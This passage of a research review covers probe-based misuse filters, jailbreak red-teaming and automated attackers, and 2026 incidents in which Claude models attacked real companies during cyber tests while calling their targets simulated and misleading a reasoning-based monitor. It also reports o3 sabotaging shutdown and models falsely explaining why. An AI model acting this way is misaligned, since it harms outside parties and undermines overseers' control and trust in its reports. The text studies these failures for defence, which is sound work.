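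Real CVs contain other clues to race and gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which found that hobbies and languages could still produce bias in anonymised CVs. In the study that Bot Mutiny describes, a classifier could identify the intended gender of AI-written CVs 81% of the time after the researchers had removed direct references to it. The test with colleges suggests that the midpoint edit is most useful for clues like these. An employer could also anonymise CVs and use the edit together. Karvonen and Marks found that the edit worked better than instructions, but they did not compare it with fine-tuning a model to ignore race and gender.

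Other research suggests caution about editing. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse, which an MMLU score would not reveal. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing features because they correlated with race was counterproductive. Removing features that contributed to biased answers worked, but it increased bias by 75% when the features were related to education. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods do not reliably give different groups equal outcomes, and uses reinforcement learning to search for better edits.

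None of these studies reports an employer or vendor using the midpoint edit. One obstacle is that customers of closed models such as Claude and Gemini can't edit activations, as Hoffstedde and colleagues point out.

Bias in deployed hiring software may also need a different remedy. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged Black applicants enough to count as adverse impact under US employment law. For Asian applicants, the figure was 15%. Earlier research had pooled all the positions and found little adverse impact.

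For Black applicants, this is the opposite of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found, but the two studies measure different things. Matched CVs show whether a system treats equally qualified people differently. Real applicants' CVs differ, so a system that ignores race can still reject one group more often because of its other criteria. Neutralising a race direction would not necessarily change that disparity.

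## Detecting misuse in deployed models

Companies that run chatbots have to deal with users who want help with serious crimes. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) argues that the danger comes less from AI developing new exploits than from attackers working faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

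Safety training does not stop all such requests, so developers also monitor conversations while the model is in use. A second language model can read every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds very little cost because it uses activations that the first model has already computed.

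### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous, and its filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are dangerous, $t$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it flags, the chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

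| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 900 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 900 | 15% |

The two lower rates are the shares of live traffic that Anthropic's filters refused in 2025 and 2026. Since almost all traffic is harmless, these rates are close to the false-alarm rates. Even at 0.05%, most flags in this example are wrong, and each wrong flag may turn away a student or a researcher. A filter can flag far more conversations if it passes them to a better check instead of refusing them.

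### Anthropic's text classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a filter that does not use the model's internals. The team wrote a "constitution" defining harmful and acceptable content, generated training examples from it, and trained two text classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

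*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifier-based filter. Testers had found attacks that got through because each classifier saw only the prompt or only the reply. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers then found serious attacks about half as often per attempt, but the filter cost 50% more to run.

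The team then split the work into two stages. A small text classifier checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first stage costs $c$, and a share $e$ goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$C = c + e.$$

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one, so $C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of the cost. Replacing that stage with a probe makes $c$ almost zero. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so $C$ falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. This agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

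### A probe that works while the model writes

The probe is linear and uses activations from every layer. The researchers estimate that a probe of this kind on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

Training it presents a problem, because each label describes a whole exchange but the filter has to act before the reply is finished. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening and differ only later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal. They then weight the penalty $\ell$ at each position by the averaged score $\bar z_t$:

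$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −3, −3 and 4, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores during its harmless opening therefore add almost nothing to the loss. If it is harmless, the confident false alarm at the end makes the loss large.

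The researchers compared the probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks. It did better than the small text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

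Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than either alone or the two text classifiers together. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the larger classifier could each catch some of what the other missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

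### Cost, refusals and attack tests

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier also scores the exchange, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 to break the system. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

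| Filter | Relative cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

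The probe clearly saves money, but there is only weak evidence that it makes the filter harder to break. At the two-stage text system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, so finding only one is not surprising. The probe system also refused slightly more traffic than the two text systems before it. Most of the drop from the original 0.38% refusal rate came earlier, since Anthropic's updated version of the separate classifiers already refused only 0.073% of traffic.

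Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. Experts outside the reward programme had found such an attack on the two-stage text system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The two-stage design does not depend on interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI first uses a fast text classifier to recognise conversations about biology, then runs a more compute-intensive check on them.

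### Why Gemini's probes missed attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to screen for because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The team trained the probes mainly on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on long prompts that contained a request and a lot of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

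The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 8 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a 200-token prompt the average is 1.25, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt the average is almost −1, so the probe misses the same request. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but the weights must add up to 1, so a huge amount of irrelevant text can still outweigh the request.

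Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem and creates another. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a 200-token prompt has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one:

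$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t,$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. A short request can now stand out from any amount of other text, and a single stray token has less influence.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
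|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Probe using highest scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Probe using ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

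In the last column, which also includes other tests, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack because dangerous requests are rare.

Training directly on long prompts also worked well, but it required 22 times the computing resources because the activations did not fit in the chips' fast memory. The team also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 designs, which came to use the highest scores, as the researchers' design did. Its best probe did about as well as theirs.

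### Probes and a language model reading the prompt

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But when another AI had reworded the requests to avoid detection, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Flash also did better when a conversation became harmful over several turns.

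Combining the two methods seems best, as at Anthropic. In Google's version, the probe decides the clear cases, whether harmless or harmful, and only the uncertain ones go to Flash. This had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in error may be due to chance. Flash was also prompted rather than trained for the task, and a trained text classifier like Anthropic's would be harder to beat.

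Google has used these findings to put probes for cyber misuse into Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the filter. They tested the probes only on prompts, so catching a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt would need another check.

### What the attacks contributed, and what the probes explain

Anthropic's designers learned from attacks on their earlier filter that a classifier needs to see the prompt and reply together. That lesson concerned text and would have been just as useful without a probe, which they added to save money. At Google, experts wrote or collected the attack prompts, and the probe's failure on long inputs shaped the design. The team found this failure by testing with artificial long prompts before relying on the probe in a product. They used publicly known jailbreaks only as a test.

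Neither project traced how a model comes to help an attacker. Anthropic trained its probe on scores that a text classifier had given to whole exchanges. The probe combines activations from every layer without identifying what any of them represent, so it can detect misuse but not explain it. Probes of this kind rely on a general finding of interpretability research, that simple classifiers can often read a concept from activations, but neither team needed a sparse autoencoder or a circuit to use it.

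Anthropic's probe and text classifier make different mistakes even though they were trained on much the same examples, so the activations may contain useful information that the text classifier misses. Identifying this information might show which attacks would evade both.

Self-assessment, a newer method, has some of the probe's compute advantage but doesn't read activations. After Claude replies, Anthropic adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation for misuse. This takes little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for refusing requests, as the example of 10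 million conversations shows, but self-assessment is used to rank conversations for human review.

Since June 2026, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It also gives a one-sentence reason, whereas a probe gives only a number. But it comes too late to block the reply, and it depends on the judgement of a model that the user may have just manipulated.

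### Automated attackers

Human testers produced the strong results of January 2026. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with human tests of its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

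The system, called Anvil, uses Claude to search for weaknesses. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives its results on eight questions with each of three generations of live classifiers. Anvil's jailbreaks were more serious than those found by people in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally serious in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to get significantly harmful information. In one test, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

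Anthropic's filters still make attacks harder. In cybersecurity tests, they increased the number of messages an attacker needed by up to 28 times. An outsider would also have trouble running the same search with Claude, whose safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic left them on.

Anthropic also uses Anvil to improve its defences, including classifiers meant to stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Against newer versions of these classifiers, Anvil had to send about three times as many requests before half its sessions succeeded. In live traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other changes at the same time, so these improvements are not all due to Anvil.

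A filter can also fail because it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that disabled blocking and logging of flagged conversations for about 50,000 contractors. A more accurate probe would not have helped. Cunningham and colleagues warned in January that faults in the surrounding software can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

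*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The November essay proposes laws that would require testing and auditing and slow frontier development. Anvil's results suggest that such tests should include automated attackers, because a filter that resists people for weeks may resist an automated attacker for only a day or two.

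## Test awareness and the 2026 attacks on real systems

In several tests, Claude models attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack, often while writing that their surroundings were simulated. Misuse filters are designed for danger that comes from the user, but here it came from the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier shown almost the opposite problem, because it often recognised tests and then behaved unusually well. In both cases, investigators needed to know what the model thought its situation was, and they could not simply rely on what it wrote.

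### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in simulated situations where it could deceive or harm people. According to the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. Its good behaviour could therefore have come from good training or from recognising the test.

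The remarks alone could not have distorted the results much. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $q$ of the runs in which it suspects nothing, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share $a$ of runs. The tester then measures a misbehaviour rate of

$$m = (1-a)\,q.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test ($q$), and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 13% of runs ($a$), the tester measures 8.7%, which is close to the true rate of 10%. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs but seldom mentions it, the tester measures 1%. The serious worry is suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and counting its remarks about being tested can't rule that out.

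Anthropic's researchers looked for test awareness in the model's activations. They found a direction for it by comparing activations on text about tests with those on text about real use, then repeated the safety tests while steering the model away from that direction. Misbehaviour rose moderately in some of the tests, so part of the model's good record had come from recognising that it was being tested. The fact that the rise was only moderate offers limited reassurance about the rest of the record, because steering may not have removed all of the model's suspicion that it was in a test.

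Suppressing sparse autoencoder features related to tests and fake scenarios worked no better than suppressing the simple direction. With either method, a rise in misbehaviour means little unless random directions of the same size have a smaller effect, because pushing activations far enough in any direction can disturb a model.

Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise, which requires no access to a model's activations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. AISI reports that models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri, the open-source testing tool it was based on. Steering can still be useful when a model recognises a realistic test, and it lets a developer estimate how much that recognition affects the model's behaviour.

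### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

The 2026 incidents happened during evaluations, not commercial use. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released products. Claude was wrongly told in the prompts that it had no internet access, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

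Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers four incidents and seven runs.

| Model | How it described its target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one company's database |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Broke into one company's systems, then recognised the company as real and stopped |
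| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | Took user data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outside party's machine after failing to abandon a broken task |

Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million more and found nothing else as severe. The assessment examines the first three incidents in depth and identifies two faults, both of which were worst in Mythos 5. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

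### What Mythos 5 wrote and how it answered questions

Mythos 5 wrote throughout its run that the internet it had reached was simulated. Early on it reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the registry were real, but in the same passage it concluded that the registry was probably fake. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors.

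Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on a real system by showing each tool output it had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted them that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as simulated in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were real in 27%.

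The 79% and 1% figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question while Mythos 5 was volunteering remarks and could have noticed something without mentioning it. But that can't explain the 72% of cases in which Mythos 5 wrote that the system was simulated. Something about the context had changed how it read the same evidence.

The researchers also cut the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 answered that they might up to 88% of the time. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and was close to zero by the time Mythos 5 published the package, although the model had seen no new evidence that it was in a simulation. The share then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which the system replaces a long transcript with a summary.

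Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, in 27% of answers compared with 13% normally. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 2% or less.

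These contradictions mean that some of the answers were not honest reports of a settled belief, but they don't show which ones, or whether there was a settled belief at all. Anthropic found no evidence in the written reasoning that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading.

### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

Resampling gets around some of this by testing what the model does. Researchers edit a transcript, restart the model from that point, and count how often it takes the same action. When a rerun takes several steps, another Claude model simulates the replies from outside systems, so nothing reaches the real internet.

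If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Anthropic reran the scenario from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, adding details that suggested a real system, such as genuine security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of reruns whether Anthropic added real-looking details, fake-looking details or none.

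Mythos 5 stopped publishing the package by its original route only when the researchers added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never used that route in those reruns, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The model could respond to the fact that its target was real, but it needed far more proof than a careful person would.

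The model's recent activity was also part of the cause. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many steps the model took between reading it and taking the harmful action.

| Steps between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

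Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the other two incidents. An instruction given at the start of a task lasting many hours may have little effect by the end, so people running such a model have to repeat important restrictions or enforce them with something other than the model.

Each resampling rerun began with most of the harmful transcript already in place, so the model may have been continuing a pattern that it would not have started. The edits may also have looked artificial.

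### What the internal tools added

Failures of this kind are among the reasons Anthropic's interpretability team gave for changing its priorities. For Mythos 5 the researchers used two tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. One was the natural language autoencoder. The other was the template lens, which tests an activation for one word at a time. For a word $w$, it averages the activations $h_i$ found just before each of the word's $N_w$ appearances in a large body of text,

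$$\mu_w = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i\,:\,x_{i+1}=w} h_i,$$

and measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. If the activation looks like the ones that usually come before "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even though it writes something confident.

Anthropic reports three results for Mythos 5:

- In sentences describing the environment as simulated, the template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The sentences themselves contained no hedging.
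- Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that it was real, with nothing in the surrounding text to suggest it.
- The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising. To count, the signal had to appear in at least three of five descriptions generated from the same answer.

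All three results suggest that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but they are small. The difference in uncertainty words is 3.4 positions in every hundred. At 190 of the 234 actions, the autoencoder gave no sign that the environment was real. Where it did, the word "real" may not have meant much. One description referred to a real payment page having loaded, which could mean only that the page worked. Anthropic points out that the rationalising answers also have an innocent reading, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on and "building a justification" may just describe the text.

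Results for the internal research model were similar. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder described 10 of the 210 as rationalising. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is a sensible control, but if it included only the other 15 of the 225 answers, fewer than one example would be expected at the same rate, so finding none would mean little.

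Anthropic calls the white-box evidence only weakly suggestive and inconclusive by itself. The autoencoder can produce made-up details, and the template lens's single-word scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic most trusts written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It has less trust in resampling and internal tools, which are sensitive to how they are set up.

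That ranking seems to put too much trust in written reasoning. Experience helps researchers recognise a method's failures, but Anthropic was misled in July when it took written reasoning at face value. The reruns don't depend on the model describing itself correctly. Anthropic is also most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the reruns, because a badly calibrated AI grader should distort both conditions in much the same way. The case for biased reasoning and recklessness would stand without the internal tools. Those tools address a narrower question, whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it kept out of its written reasoning, and they haven't settled it yet.

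### How the July account changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. According to the paper, the models believed, arguably with reason, that what they found was part of the exercise. It also noted that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

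The September study cast doubt on much of this. When the researchers reran the internal research model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the encouraging outcome in July may have been luck. It never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. The model had also tested whether the internet was real and misread the results. It interpreted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy shown the same observations one at a time interpreted 66% that way.

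Opus 4.7 had a different fault. In 89% of answers it said that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission to be there. When the original transcript was rerun, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed that rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading of pages and data. A note from the operator cut it to zero. A developer who assumed that every model had mistaken reality for a simulation would have tried to fix the wrong problem in Opus 4.7.

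Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said about them. Nearly all the evidence for this revision came from reading the transcripts more closely, asking questions and rerunning edited versions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

UK AISI had its own incident in July. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Here too the usual cyber safeguards were off, but AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so a mistaken statement that they had no access can't explain the actions.

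In the worst case, Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a piece of public software, whom it called a persona. AISI and Anthropic both published assessments on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task in simulation from a compaction summary and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

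This looks harsher than Anthropic's result, in which one clear sentence stopped the original plan. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the output the model had just received, while AISI's additions were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's experiment with reminders shows how quickly older instructions lose their effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more than any other model tested. Every invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion.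 The researchers suspect that training to complete tasks is the cause, but they lacked the information about training to check.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Attempts at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
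| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate was roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own simulation, but that rate covers more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and an automated auditor tried to provoke them. The two sets of figures therefore don't conflict.

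Both are hard to interpret because a model may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are simulated, and may hold back if it thinks somebody is testing its alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' outputs were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. For the newer Claude models, the worry is that they attacked less because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified one in 45% of answers when asked afterwards. Later Claude models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

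Steering might help separate the two. Researchers could suppress Opus 5.5's representation of being in a test, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the model still refuses to attack. AISI's study relied on the models' actions and writing, and its researchers acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify what the models wrote.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is reviewing both sets of incidents. Its initial agreement with Anthropic gives it eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission to interview employees about confidential matters. The September and October assessments describe its review as still to come, so they contain no METR findings.

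### Where the safeguards came from

Most of the changes were made without the internal tools, and some came before the models' behaviour had been explained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days before the full assessment, describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment before they take effect. Anthropic also asked outside testers to isolate their systems, to check that each challenge can be solved, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

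The incidents led to new tests. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged the model's overall alignment risk to be low, and its audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its audits. UK AISI ran its simulated challenges on GPT-6 Astra before that model's release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

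The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring that relies on written reasoning. Anthropic reran the transcripts through an existing monitor, a Claude model that reviews other models' work afterward for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated persuaded it too. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, though, the monitor seems to have depended on the reasoning, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning, or never reads it, will miss one of these cases.

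The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which draw on interpretability research, would have prevented the attacks on real systems. They include probe scores like those in Anthropic's misuse filters, and they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three main transcripts. Because a single flag is enough to end a session and the exercise was itself a cyberattack, the safeguards would have stopped it almost at once, long before any model reached the internet. Testers switch them off because they don't distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

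Anthropic also searched its training for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no single cause. AI graders flagged milder forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training did not seem to be rewarding it. In about 0.025% of episodes, mostly computer-use tasks with faults that made the intended solution impossible, Mythos 5 correctly judged that the websites were simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Many training environments are simulations, so models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

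The best lead is a training experiment. Anthropic had prepared environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It later resumed training from a mid-training checkpoint of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the checkpoint had a median score of 6, the released Mythos 5 scored 4, and the version with the added environments scored 2. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out the original environments. The researchers measured the improvement by grading what the models did and wrote in 12 simulated scenarios, without using the models' activations.

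## Cases where looking inside the model added little

Anthropic got its best evidence about the 2026 attacks from rerunning edited transcripts rather than from examining the models' activations. Other investigators have explained failures without examining activations. One team traced ordinary failures through a model's layers, but most of the failures it collected did not suit the method.

### Models that prevented their own shutdown

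In July 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that several models had interfered with attempts to switch them off. Each model was solving simple maths problems when it received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes disabled the shutdown script. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even when Palisade also told it that the task might be unfinished.

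The finding resembled an old prediction that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A model might also value survival for its own sake. Palisade looked for signs of this by warning models that they would "never run again", and resistance rose in every model it tested. But Palisade thought the models had probably recognised this scenario as fiction. OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, so Palisade asked the models to explain their behaviour. Some falsely said they had been instructed to override the shutdown.

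### Reading the reasoning and changing the prompt

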